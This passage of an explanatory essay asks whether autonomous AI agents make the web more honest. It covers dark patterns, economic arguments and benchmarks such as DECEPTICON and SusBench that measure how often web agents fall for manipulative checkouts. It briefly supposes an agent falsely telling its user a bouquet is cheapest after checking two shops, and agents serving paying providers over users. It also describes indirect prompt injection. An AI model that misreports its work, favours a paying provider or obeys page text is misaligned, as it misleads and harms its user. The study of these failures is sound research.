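# Do autonomous AI agents make online information more honest or less?

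## What the question is and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser, a search engine or a payment method. Since 2025, technology companies have offered the public agents that search the web, compare products, book tables, buy things and publish text on a person's behalf. Website owners therefore increasingly write for software as well as people, and people disagree about whether this makes the web more or less honest. Some expect agents to ignore sales pressure and send business to honest sellers. Others reply that sellers can deceive agents too, and that some agents serve whoever pays their provider.

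A person asks an agent to buy a bouquet of flowers for under $30. This task comes from *DECEPTICON* (2025), in which Cuvin, Zhu and Yang used 700 web tasks to test how agents cope with manipulative websites. They first describe a human buyer in a hurry, who opens the top search result, picks a popular and reasonably priced bouquet and clicks through to payment. The buyer notices only afterwards that the site had pre-selected its most expensive bouquet and premium shipping.

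An agent on the same errand can encounter dishonesty beyond the checkout. The shop's page may leave a fee out of the price, and the florist may have written the bouquet's reviews. Florists can also try to influence the search results that determine which shops the agent looks at. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation: writing or altering web content so that AI systems find, cite or recommend it. Much of it is harmless, such as publishing a clear list of delivery areas. The agent's provider, the company that runs it, may earn a commission from only one florist. The agent may also tell its user that the bouquet is the cheapest on offer when it opened only two shops. A law that made every florist's website honest would not address the commission or the agent's false report.

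The provider's position depends on the type of agent. A user-controlled agent is one that the user brings to many sites and that no single site runs. A platform-run agent comes from the shop, marketplace or platform where the transaction takes place, so its provider has a stake in the sale from the start.

### What an agent does

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's work as a loop of thinking, acting and observing. On the flower errand, the model first plans, then acts, say by opening a florist's page, and observes what comes back. If the bouquets there start at $45, it revises the plan and tries another shop. Every turn of the loop brings in text that a stranger wrote, and the model chooses its next step partly based on that text, which is the basic reason a web page can steer an agent.

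A chatbot runs on the same kind of language model as an agent but only exchanges information with its user. An agent can also change things outside the conversation, for example by placing an order, sending an email or deleting a file. Someone who reads a misleading answer from a chatbot still has a chance to doubt it before buying anything.

Most of the people who wrote that paper work at Perplexity, which sells an agent called Comet Assistant. They repeat the company's argument that "assistant" is a better word than "agent", because a human agent serves several clients and often has conflicting incentives, while an AI assistant serves a single user. Users would want an assistant like that, but whether the products on sale work that way is part of the dispute.

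Two types of agent matter most for online honesty. A web agent operates websites by clicking, typing and reading pages. Some web agents use a view of the page in which software has labelled each button and field, while others use the pixels and pick coordinates to click. Both get much the same page that the designer made for people, including any countdown timers. A search agent runs web searches, reads the results and writes an answer or recommendation. One product can do both jobs, as Comet Assistant does. A web agent can mishandle a checkbox, whereas a search agent is more likely to be misled by a page that is fluent, relevant and false.

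The online information environment is everything online from which people and agents learn what is true or what is on offer. It includes pages, posts, reviews, adverts and interfaces. Interfaces are included because a buyer learns what a purchase includes at least as much from the checkout form as from the advert.

### Truth and presentation

Honesty in this environment has two parts, and a site can meet one without the other. The first is that claims are true. For example, the bouquet does hold a dozen roses and does arrive tomorrow. The second is that the presentation is not deceptive, meaning that the site does not arrange its choices to trick or press buyers into something they did not want. Every line of a checkout page may be accurate, including the small one that lists a vase, and the buyer may still pay for an unwanted vase because the box was already ticked. Cuvin and colleagues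 use this case, and count the trick as successful if the agent completes the order with the vase in it. Conversely, a page with no tricks in its layout may state that the florist grows its own flowers when it imports them.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research (2026), defines truthfulness as avoiding false statements. Anyone can fall short of that by mistake, whereas deceptive presentation requires a designer who intends it. For AI systems, the paper sets aside the philosophical question of whether a model can hold justified beliefs or have intentions, and judges the model by what it does. That seems workable for the web as well, since a customer who received the wrong flowers gains little from learning whether the model meant to mislead.

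The question of "more honest or less" may therefore not have a single answer. Agents could make countdown timers pointless while making fake reviews more profitable.

### Six kinds of dark pattern

A dark pattern is an interface designed to trick or pressure a user into a choice that serves the site. Earlier surveys cited by Cuvin and colleagues found dark patterns on most of the websites and apps they covered. *DECEPTICON* sorts them into six kinds, adapting a scheme of seven by Arunesh Mathur and colleagues. It merges urgency with scarcity because the two work in much the same way.

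| Kind | How it works | Example on a florist's site |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Adds a cost, product or commitment without clear consent | A box for a vase comes already ticked |
| Urgency | Creates artificial time pressure | A countdown timer restarts whenever someone reloads the page |
| Misdirection | Uses looks or wording to favour one option and obscure another | The button for refusing a greetings card is labelled "No, I don't care what they think" |
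| Social proof | Displays crowd behaviour that may be misleading or invented | A notice claims that 23 people are viewing the bouquet |
| Obstruction | Puts barriers in front of a choice the site dislikes | A flower subscription takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel |
| Forced action | Presents an unwanted step as a condition of the wanted one | The site demands a new account before payment and hides the guest checkout |

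In the tests by Cuvin and colleagues, "forced action" means a demand that the agent can always get around. They leave an alternative because an agent without one would not have been tricked by complying.

The kinds of dark pattern also differ in how they work. Urgency and social proof put pressure on a visitor's judgement, and misdirection confuses it. Sneaking bypasses judgement and relies on the visitor failing to untick a box, while obstruction adds steps. The evidence so far suggests that agents are not immune to urgency and social proof, even though software has no reason to hurry or to copy others. A dark pattern's trap rate is the share of attempts in which it gets the result its designer wanted. For both urgency and social proof, Cuvin and colleagues measured higher trap rates in agents built on models from 2024 and 2025 than in people.

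They define a dark pattern as a design that is manipulative, intentional and embedded in the interface. An accidentally confusing menu is merely poor design. Advertising also tries to get people to buy things, but law and convention nominally forbid it from using deceptive tactics. A phishing message that lures a buyer to a fake florist falls outside the definition because it isn't part of the shopping site's interface.

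### False claims and prompt injections

A false claim is an untrue statement, wherever it appears and whoever made it. Dark patterns often contain one. If nobody is counting visitors, the notice about 23 viewers is both a false claim and an example of social proof. The ticked box for the vase contains no false claim, so an agent that checked every sentence on the page against other sources would still buy the vase.

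A prompt injection is text placed in a page or message that an AI system wrongly follows as an instruction. Marchal and colleagues describe the indirect form, in which someone embeds malicious instructions in content that a model retrieves, and report that current models remain highly susceptible to it. In the flower errand, a florist's page might include a passage that directs shopping software to choose that florist. A person would find the passage odd and read on. It can work on a model because the user's request and the page's text both reach the model as language, and the model has to keep track of which one it should follow.

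Designers create dark patterns to mislead people, and agents encounter them because they use the same sites. Attackers write prompt injections only for machines, often in parts of the page that people never see. A page can therefore give people honest information while deceiving their agents.

The defences also differ. An agent needs a second source to check a false claim, and it needs to inspect the whole form before paying to catch a pre-ticked box. Neither check helps much against an injection, which the agent can resist only by treating a page's text as information and never as an order. For tests with injections, fake offers or planted pages, researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which an agent does or recommends what the manipulator wanted.

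### Readers, intermediaries and authors

Agents could change the honesty of the web in three ways, one of which is as readers. When an agent picks a florist, the florist earns money, and other florists have a reason to copy whatever got it picked. The hope that agents will make honesty profitable rests mainly on this mechanism, but the result depends on how the agent chooses. An agent cannot inspect the flowers, so it uses a proxy, a measurable sign that stands in for what matters, such as a star rating for quality or the number of agreeing pages for truth. If the proxy is easy to fake, the agent rewards those who fake it.

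Agents also act as intermediaries, passing claims to people who may never open the original page. Marchal and colleagues see real promise in this role, because an agent could check a lawyer's or financial broker's advice for conflicts of interest, explain the jargon and suggest questions. This would help most where laypeople now know least. But they also note that how current models weigh conflicting sources remains largely opaque. People who rely on an agent's summary therefore accept a weighting that they can't inspect and that the developer largely can't inspect either.

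The third role is author. Agents write reviews, posts, product descriptions and articles, and by one estimate in the same paper, AI wrote about 9% of newly published US news articles in whole or in part. Several agents could also publish sources that agree and appear to be independent, which Marchal and colleagues call a false consensus.

These roles feed one another. In one scenario from the paper, an agent assigned to report on the mood of the market picks up a fictional social media story about a company's coming collapse and reports it as news. Other AI systems then take in the report and spread it further. To any system that counts agreeing pages, the story looks better supported with each repetition, though nobody has added any evidence. The paper presents this as a possibility and does not document a case, but the scenario is harder to dismiss because none of the agents needs to be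 malicious or even unusually careless.

### How widely people use agents in late 2026

Many people already get web content second-hand through AI systems. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 42% use chatbots to search for information and 60% read the AI summaries above search results. Neither figure measures the use of autonomous agents.

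Delegating whole tasks is much less common. In a March poll by Ipsos (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, 48% of people who had used an AI service in the past week had ever used one to search the web, and 9% had ever used a system that completed tasks autonomously. Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, reports a June survey for the public relations firm Channel V Media in which 8% of US adults used agentic AI and 40% would hand over at least one everyday task. The 40% should be discounted somewhat because no single task attracted more than about 12% of respondents, and the firm sells help with showing up in AI answers.

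Both surveys came before the autumn's launches. Meta's personal agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Because opening an account is easy, weekly use is a better measure of actual use. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which draws on internal company data from the weeks after the launch, reports that just over 3 million people made at least one request to the agent each week.

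The gap between advice and action is clearest in shopping. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to US retail sites on Cyber Monday grew 91% from the year before. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that on Black Friday, three days earlier, more than half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150. For now, a florist who wants to profit from deceiving an AI system has far more to gain by influencing its recommendations than its purchases.

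## The economic argument that AI agents will reward honesty

The economic case for expecting agents to make the web more honest rests on the time and effort that careful shopping takes. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) start from Ronald Coase's 1937 idea that transaction costs, the costs of using a market, shape how people organise their economic lives. Finding prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side delivers all take human time. The economists think agents could do much of this work at very low cost, and they ask how buyers and sellers would then behave.

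### From cheap search to better products

A person buying flowers may look at three shops because each one takes a few minutes, while an agent could compare prices and delivery terms at fifty. Economists have long blamed many poor purchases on the time and attention that comparison takes, so Shahidi and colleagues expect buyers with agents to find better offers. They add that an agent has no reason to hurry and could start negotiating a summer rental more than a year ahead, with many landlords at once.

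They also expect a sophisticated agent to resist nudges, which are designs that steer a choice without changing what is on offer, and to ignore adverts with no informational or signalling value. An advert that states a price is informative. An expensive campaign can signal that the seller expects repeat customers, because without them the seller would struggle to earn the money back. A line calling the roses the most romantic in the world has neither kind of value. Firms that profit from predictable human mistakes would lose most. For example, many people choose a phone contract that doesn't fit their usage, and the phone company profits from the mismatch. An agent that knew their usage could pick a better contract.

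Such mistakes can earn sellers a lot of money. In a large experiment, the ticket marketplace StubHub showed some customers its fees from the start and others only at the end of checkout. *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees* (Foy, 2021) reports that people spent about 21% more when the fees came last. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2021) found that showing fees late made prices hard to compare, and that people bought more and better tickets than when they saw the fees up front. An agent that added up the full price of every ticket before choosing would take this profit away.

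If agents consistently send customers to better offers, sellers get clearer information about what people want and profit from improving their products instead of their persuasion. Each improvement gives agents a better offer to find, which Shahidi and colleagues describe as a virtuous cycle. In a published comment on their chapter, *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, the economist David Rothschild of Microsoft Research describes an optimistic scenario in which firms move their advertising money into improving their products and validating their quality. A florist might pay for an independent freshness check instead of a banner advert.

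Honesty is mostly a by-product in this argument. If agents ignore pressure tactics, sellers stop profiting from them. But an agent that sends customers to the better offer punishes a false claim only if it detects the falsehood. Shahidi and colleagues begin from a market in which agents can consider every option with complete information. No florist in such a market could lie successfully about where the roses grew, so the conclusion that agents will reward honesty depends largely on this assumption.

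### When a trick stops paying

An invented example shows how good agents would have to be before sellers gave up a dark pattern. Suppose a florist pre-ticks a box that adds a vase to the order. The trick earns *g* dollars each time it works and costs *c* dollars each time it fails, because some of the visitors who notice it leave. If *t* is the trap rate averaged over all visitors, the florist's expected profit from the trick is *t* × *g* − (1 − *t*) × *c* per visit, which is positive when *t* exceeds *c*/(*g* + *c*). If *g* is $4 and *c* is $1, the trick is profitable as long as it catches more than 20% of visitors.

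Suppose people fall for the ticked box 31% of the time, the human average that Cuvin and colleagues measured, and agents 5% of the time, a figure chosen to suit the hopeful view. If agents make a share *s* of the visits, the average trap rate is 31% − 26% × *s*. It drops below 20% once agents make about 42% of visits, and the florist then does better without the ticked box. In Cuvin and colleagues' tests, however, dark patterns succeeded against agents in over 70% of tasks. At that rate, each agent that replaces a person makes the trick more profitable.

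| Share of visits made by agents | Profit per 100 visits if agents fall for the trick 5% of the time | Profit per 100 visits if agents fall for it 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $55 | $55 |
| 20% | $29 | $94 |
| 40% | $3 | $133 |
| 60% | −$23 | $172 |
| 100% | −$75 | $250 |

Agents could fall for tricks less often than people do and still leave those tricks profitable. If agents fell for the ticked box 25% of the time, they would do better than the average person, but the trick would be profitable even if agents made every visit, because 25% is above the threshold.

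The threshold also depends heavily on how much the florist loses when the trick fails. A visitor who spots the box may untick it and still buy the flowers. If the average loss is only ten cents per failure, the trick is profitable at any trap rate above about 2.4%, so it would still make money on the agents with a 5% trap rate. If switching shops takes no effort, more of the visitors who notice the trick will leave, which raises the average loss. At $1.80 per failure, the trick would lose money even if every visitor were human.

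The example assumes that everyone sees the same page. A florist that could recognise agents might show them an honest checkout and keep the ticked box for people. Agents also still place far too few orders to give most shops a reason to redesign a checkout for them.

### How sellers might respond

Shahidi and colleagues don't claim that the virtuous cycle must happen, and they point to an earlier forecast that went wrong. Many economists expected the internet to end price dispersion, where the same product sells at different prices in different shops. They reasoned that buyers could compare prices in seconds, so sellers would have to undercut one another until little profit remained. *Price Setting in Online Markets* (Gorodnichenko, Sheremirov and Talavera, 2014) tested this with daily US and UK listings from a large shopping platform and found considerable dispersion, with pricing patterns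 broadly similar to those in physical shops.

One explanation Shahidi and colleagues offer for the forecast's failure is that people's time grows more valuable as they become more productive, so they still give up a lot to search even when searching gets faster. That should matter much less for agents. Their other explanations are more worrying. One is that when products differ, easier search helps buyers find the one that suits them, which makes them less inclined to switch over price. Agents could strengthen this effect by matching people to products more precisely.

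Sellers can also make comparison harder on purpose, which economists call obfuscation. Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, studied retailers who got much of their business through a price search engine. For some products, easy comparison made customers extremely sensitive to price. The retailers responded with practices that made searching harder or less damaging to them, and customers were much less price-sensitive about some of their other products. This precedent counts against the hopeful view, because easy search itself gave the retailers a reason to be less open. Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to try more sophisticated obfuscation against AI agents.

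Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants*, simulated a car rental market in which language models played the renters, their assistants and six rental firms. Each rental had a headline daily rate of around $70 and two extra charges. One was a refuelling fee, which only the driver could avoid, by stopping for petrol. The other was for a pre-ticked add-on, which an assistant could cancel online before a deadline buried in the contract. Half the renters received an assistant. They ran each simulation twice, once with the firms' terms fixed and once with firms free to change them.

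Renters with assistants saved $13.70 a day when the firms' terms stayed fixed and $8.70 when the firms could adapt. The firms adapted by raising their headline rates by about $4.40 and cutting the extra fees. This reduced renters' savings but made prices more honest, since more of the bill appeared where people could see it. The main exception was a cruder tactic, accepting cancellations only by phone. Assistants normally completed 97% of cancellations in time, but at most 13% when they had to be made by phone.

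These results may make real markets look more honest than they are. The simulated renters opened the small print on 82.5% of days, whereas field tracking of real shoppers found a rate of 0.1% to 1%, so the firms faced unusually attentive customers from the start. When Huang and Xiao used a different language model to play the firms, most of the fees disappeared. Much of the honesty in the simulation therefore came from the models playing the firms, and real rental companies may not behave like either model.

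AI agents can also affect people who don't use them. Armstrong (2015), in *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, describes two ways savvy buyers affect everyone else. They protect other buyers when they compare prices and sellers must offer everyone the same deal, as in the florist example once the ticked box is removed. But if sellers profit from add-ons that only unwary buyers purchase, competition passes some of that profit on as a low headline price, and the unwary pay for the savvy buyers' bargains. Armstrong shows that small changes in a model's assumptions can turn one situation into the other. Huang and Xiao did not detect a burden on renters who never had an assistant. Those renters' average spending rose by $0.40 a day, with a confidence interval from −$0.60 to $1.30.

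Sellers also may not receive the clear information that the argument assumes. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which buyers check sellers before purchase and later buyers learn from the results. Cheaper checks helped buyers in the long run, but more thorough checks sometimes did harm because of what the marketplace recorded. Suppose some agents reject a caterer because of a guest's allergy and others because the date is taken. If the marketplace records only that the caterer failed, later buyers may avoid a good business. Thorough agents reward a reliable seller more dependably if the platform also shares why each check failed.

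Shahidi and colleagues also expect a response in the form of content designed specifically to influence agents, and they note that an industry has already formed around it. In Rothschild's similar pessimistic scenario, businesses pay for preferred access to agents that is unrelated to what the consumer wants. Some of that money may go to the agent's provider.

### The same hope for knowledge

Marchal and colleagues make a parallel argument about information. They use "epistemic AI agent" for a system that pursues knowledge-related goals without continuous human input and, in doing so, changes what other people can learn. Such an agent could serve as an "epistemic backstop", a last line of defence against deception. It would flag bad reasoning and claims that failed verification while its user read a speech or an article, and it could filter out clickbait. If enough readers had one, a politician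 or publisher would gain less from a false claim, just as the florist gains less from a countdown timer that everyone ignores.

The backstop is conditional on agents deserving trust, and Marchal and colleagues name three properties that would earn it.

The first is demonstrable competence. An agent should be able to tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, which current models often confuse. It should keep up with events, so that when it learns of a new pope, it also revises what it believes about the Church's positions. It should also examine every source a claim passed through before reaching it, including other agents. Most existing tests check something easier, such as whether a citation supports the sentence it follows.

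The second property, falsifiability, means that people can check an agent's conclusion and show if it is wrong. The agent would provide a record of its evidence, how much weight it gave to conflicting sources, and what would change its conclusion. This is hard to achieve now because the reasoning a model writes out can be a plausible story composed after the fact. Detailed explanations are also risky, since people sometimes trust a system more simply because it explains itself.

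The third is virtuous behaviour, which includes telling the truth, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and revising beliefs when the evidence changes. Marchal and colleagues say that today's agents do not seek truth for its own sake. A model may check that a citation exists because its training rewarded verified citations, and it will tend to check only as much as the reward required.

They also argue that trust in agents depends on surrounding institutions, just as trust in human experts depends on peer review and penalties for dishonesty. The institutions they propose for agents are verifiable credentials, signed records of who made each piece of content, and protected collections of human-vetted knowledge. Signed records would make it harder for one author to pose as many, but they would not show that a claim is true, since a florist can sign a false statement about its roses.

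The market argument and the knowledge argument have the same weak point, which is that agents have to judge by proxies.

### Signs of reliability and the cost of faking them

A sign of reliability is informative only while the reliable can afford it and faking it costs everyone else more than it earns them. Economists call this costly signalling, an idea from Michael Spence's 1973 work on how job applicants show their ability.

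Suppose 200 good reviews bring a florist $500 in extra profit. A good florist collects them from satisfied customers at almost no cost. A bad one has to buy them, and at $5 each they cost $1,000, so it doesn't, and an agent can use the reviews to identify good florists. If a language model can write reviews for a cent each, 200 cost $2, so every florist can have them and an agent can no longer use them to tell good florists from bad ones.

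Agents can also undermine a sign by relying on it. If they send so many customers to well-reviewed florists that 200 reviews become worth $5,000, buying them at the old price of $1,000 becomes profitable. Marchal and colleagues add that agents trained on overlapping data may judge evidence similarly. A fake that works on one agent is then likely to work on many, which raises its value further.

Two studies of Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, show that carefully tailored applications lost value as a sign of a good worker. Tailoring an application used to take effort, and better workers found it easier. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimates that before language models arrived, an application one standard deviation more tailored than another improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, in a sample where bids ran from $30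 to $250. After the models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

In April 2023 the site gave some of its paying members a tool that wrote tailored applications with one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52% afterwards. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise past jobs and are harder to fake. The correlation between those scores and replies rose by 22%.

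It is less clear how much damage the loss of a sign does. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the same market without written applications, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. But Cui and colleagues studied actual outcomes in the months after the launch and found no change in overall hiring, pay or job completion. Employers could turn to another sign, though it probably favours established workers over newcomers. Employers with recent hiring experience discounted tailored applications the most, perhaps because they knew the applicants well enough to notice the change. An agent would also have to notice such a change, and one that learned from older data might keep relying on a sign that had become worthless.

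Shahidi and colleagues recognise the problem and warn of congestion, in which employers receive so many low-effort applications that the right candidate becomes harder to find. They expect platforms to respond by once again making signals expensive or difficult to send, such as by charging for each post or requiring proof that a human wrote it. This is probably the best answer to the proxy objection, but it depends on action by platforms and regulators rather than on agents making good purchases.

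People also use proxies, often poor ones. Rothschild complains that researchers tend to compare agents with a nearly all-knowing decision-maker instead of the fallible people they would replace. An agent that sometimes believes fake reviews could still improve the web if its user would have believed more of them.

### What has to be true for agents to reward honesty

The hopeful argument depends on premises that experiments and incidents can test:

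- Agents fall for dark patterns less often than people do, and seldom enough that the patterns stop paying.
- Agents can tell a real offer or shop from a fake one, even when the fake looks like the better deal.
- Planting pages or reviews costs more than the resulting recommendations earn.
- When sources conflict, agents give more weight to the reliable ones, and don't simply go by how many agree or how confident they sound.
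- Companies and governments that write for AI systems mostly supply accurate information, because that works better than propaganda.
- An agent works for its user even when sellers pay its provider.
- An agent that has reached a correct judgement keeps it when someone argues with it or when other agents disagree.
- Agents that check websites and posts find real dishonesty, and somebody acts on what they find.
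- Agents don't add more false statements to the web than they help to remove.

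## Experiments on web agents and dark patterns

Cuvin and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether agents fall for dark patterns less often than people do. They gave the DECEPTICON tasks to six web agents and 200 people, and the agents fell for the dark patterns about twice as often. Another experiment found no difference between agents and people. Comparing the studies helps to separate the tricks that reliably work on agents from those that work only in some conditions.

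### The DECEPTICON results

For 600 of the tasks, language models wrote websites for businesses such as shops, phone companies and event sites, and built a dark pattern into each. Human checkers discarded almost 70% of the candidate tasks, for example because the dark pattern didn't work or the task had no solution. The other 100 tasks used archived copies of real pages that contained dark patterns. Each agent made ten attempts at each task, with up to 15 steps per attempt.

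Each generated task also has a control version without the dark pattern. The agents completed at least 98.7% of these and never produced the result the dark pattern's designer wanted. The tasks were therefore easy, and the dark patterns caused the failures.

On the generated tasks, the trap rate ranged from 59.6% for an agent using OpenAI's o3 to 78.5% for one using GPT-4o. The other four agents used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so all the models tested are from 2024 and 2025. People who had not been told that the study was about dark patterns fell for 31.0% of the traps. On the real pages, the agents' rates ranged from 55.0% to 71.4%, and the human rate was 33.4%.

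| Kind of dark pattern | Trap rate for the six agents | Trap rate for people |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 50–86% | 55% |
| Urgency | 50–88% | 23% |
| Misdirection | 47–66% | 23% |
| Social proof | 60–94% | 18% |
| Obstruction | 86–100% | 44% |
| Forced action | 46–72% | 34% |

The gap was widest for social proof and narrowest for sneaking. People also did badly on sneaking, and the o3 agent did slightly better than them.

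The agents' written reasoning showed three common failures. Some agents ignored the trap, for instance by never mentioning a donation that had appeared in the cart. Others trusted the page's claims. One agent had to choose between two air fryers that both cost $882.90, and picked the one advertised as reduced from $1,669.99 because it seemed better value. Others recognised the trick but reasoned badly about it. One correctly called a double negative about data sharing deceptive, then misread it and gave the consent it was trying to refuse. Cuvin and colleagues expect the first two failures to be easier to fix than faulty reasoning, which they think will become less common only as models become more capable.

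### Whether stronger models are easier to trap

They also conclude, more worryingly, that larger models and models that reason for longer are easier to manipulate. If so, the hopeful argument would get weaker with each new generation of agents.

The main evidence comes from tests of four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba. The trap rate rose from 38.5% for the smallest to 73.7% for the largest (a more detailed table in the paper gives 43.8% for the smallest). But task success also rose, from 11.7% to 38.6%. An agent that gets lost on the shop's home page never reaches the ticked box, so it counts as having avoided the trap. Subtracting both rates from 100% gives the minimum share of attempts in which the agent neither finished the task nor fell for the trap.

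| Model and setting | Trap rate | Task success | Neither, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 43.8% | 11.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 58.8% | 11.5% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 72.6% | 23.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 73.7% | 38.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 256 reasoning tokens | 38.5% | 16.4% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2,048 tokens | 57.7% | 38.5% | 3.8% |
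| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16,384 tokens | 71.2% | 26.9% | 1.9% |
| o3, low reasoning effort | 67.2% | 41.8% | 0% |
| o3, medium effort | 68.0% | 38.5% | 0% |
| o3, high effort | 70.2% | 40.4% | 0% |

Incompetence probably explains much of the Qwen trend. The smallest model neither fell into the trap nor completed the task in at least 44.5% of attempts. Between the two largest models, which seldom failed to do either, the trap rate barely changed while success rose by 15 percentage points. The step from 3 to 7 billion parameters is harder to explain this way, because the trap rate rose by 15 points with no gain in success. The 7-billion model may have got further into each site before failing, but the published rates aren't enough to tell.

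The Gemini results are better evidence for the claim. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens instead of 2,048, the model fell for more traps and completed fewer tasks. In one task, a pop-up urged visitors to secure a particular air fryer before it was gone. With the smaller budget, the model dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and bought a different air fryer. With the larger budget, it also closed the pop-up, but later decided that the promotion might be a clue to a worthwhile product and bought the advertised one. But o3's trap rate and task success changed little with reasoning effort, and GPT-5 fell for somewhat fewer traps than the older GPT-4o.

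Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, more carefully separated agents' incompetence from their resistance to dark patterns. They built TrickyArena, a set of four websites with 14 dark patterns that researchers can switch on and off, and LiteAgent, a program that runs different agents and records every click. When faced with a single dark pattern, six agents, all using GPT-4o, fell for it 41% of the time on average, ranging from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern.

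Agent-E's 12% is weak evidence that it resists dark patterns, because it failed the task without falling for the trap in 66% of its runs. Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of 50 such failures by the three weakest agents, and in most, the agent had stalled or given up before the trap could work. No agent both finished the task and avoided the dark pattern in more than 22% of its runs.

Competence only partly explains how often agents fall for dark patterns. On sites without them, Skyvern completed 72% of tasks and another agent, DoBrowser, completed 73%. Yet Skyvern fell for 72% of the traps and DoBrowser for 46%. Both used GPT-4o, so the difference must come largely from the software around the model, which controls what the model receives from a page and what actions it can take. Cuvin and colleagues, by contrast, had attributed susceptibility mainly to the model.

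Testing one trick at a time may also make agents look safer than they are. Ersoy and colleagues cite a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer protection bodies abroad, which found several possible dark patterns on 67% of the sites and apps examined. In their own tests, some tricks that failed alone worked in combination. One agent ignored an advert asking for political donations when it was the only dark pattern on a news site, but clicked its "donate now" button when the site also had three obstructive pop-ups.

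### Why SusBench found no gap between agents and people

In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to insert dark patterns into 55 live commercial websites, including those of Amazon and Starbucks. They wrote 313 tasks and gave samples of them to 29 people, 25 of whom believed the dark patterns were part of the original websites. People fell for 32.5% of the dark patterns and five AI agents fell for 32% to 38%, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.

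People fell for almost the same share of traps in SusBench as in DECEPTICON, but agents fell for about half as many, even when the models were the same. GPT-5 fell for 71% of the traps in DECEPTICON and 32% in SusBench. Claude Sonnet 4 fell for 68% in DECEPTICON and 34% or 38% in SusBench, depending on the software around it.

In SusBench, people fell for a pre-selected option 56% of the time and agents 63% to 87% of the time, close to DECEPTICON's results for sneaking (hidden additions). When a site put an extra fee behind a link, people failed to open the link in 82% of cases and agents in at least 85%.

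SusBench and DECEPTICON report very different results for open pressure. Fake social proof worked on the SusBench agents only about 7% of the time, compared with 60% to 94% in DECEPTICON. The most likely reason is that some DECEPTICON tasks left agents more choice. The SusBench instructions were deliberately specific, and the pressure often promoted something the user hadn't asked for, such as a free trial, which an agent could decline before carrying on with the task. Some DECEPTICON tasks asked for "the best" product, so a notice that one air fryer was selling fast could look like evidence about which was best. If this explanation is right, an agent sent to buy a particular bouquet should resist a popularity notice fairly well, but one asked to choose a nice bouquet may not, and many people will want agents precisely so that they don't have to choose.

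How an agent sees a page also changes which tricks work. Agents that used only screenshots fell for 34% of the pop-up adverts in SusBench, partly because some close buttons were hard to see. Agents that also read the page's code fell for at most 7%. But two of these agents fell for more than half of the adverts disguised as ordinary buttons, while the screenshot agents fell for 16%. In some cases the software had marked the button for the model but left out the small "Advertisement" label above it.

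### Late-2025 models and the checkout

Newer models have improved unevenly. Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, tested five agents on 45 shopping tasks and used a tool called WebDecept to add seven kinds of deception to each task. With only a brief warning that websites might be untrustworthy, GPT-5.1 almost never clicked on a deceptive pop-up or banner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked on 62% of ordinary pop-ups and on every pop-up that another model had tailored to the user's task.

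All five agents went ahead with checkout every time the cart contained an item they hadn't added, leaving the item in the cart. They also went ahead every time the total was 20% higher than the listed prices justified.

These 100% rates should be read with caution. Shi and colleagues left out attempts that never reached the trap, which in DECEPTICON would have lowered the trap rate. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) notes that their benchmark also defines no safe way to complete the purchase once a total is wrong or a link leads somewhere else. An agent facing the inflated total could stay safe only by abandoning the order, whereas every DECEPTICON trap had a way around it. The extra item in the cart is a fairer test because an agent could remove it.

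The main figures describe different models and measure slightly different things:

| Study | Models tested | Trap rate for agents | Trap rate for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues, generated tasks | GPT-4o, GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | 60–79% | 31% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, an OpenAI model built on GPT-4o | 32–38% | 32.5% |
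| Ersoy and colleagues, main test | GPT-4o in six agents | 12–72% | Not tested |
| Shi and colleagues, brief warning | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0–100%, depending on the trick | Not tested |

In the earlier example, the florist's ticked box would stop being profitable only if the average trap rate fell below 20%. The rates for hidden extras in these results are all well above that.

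### Tests on 2026 models

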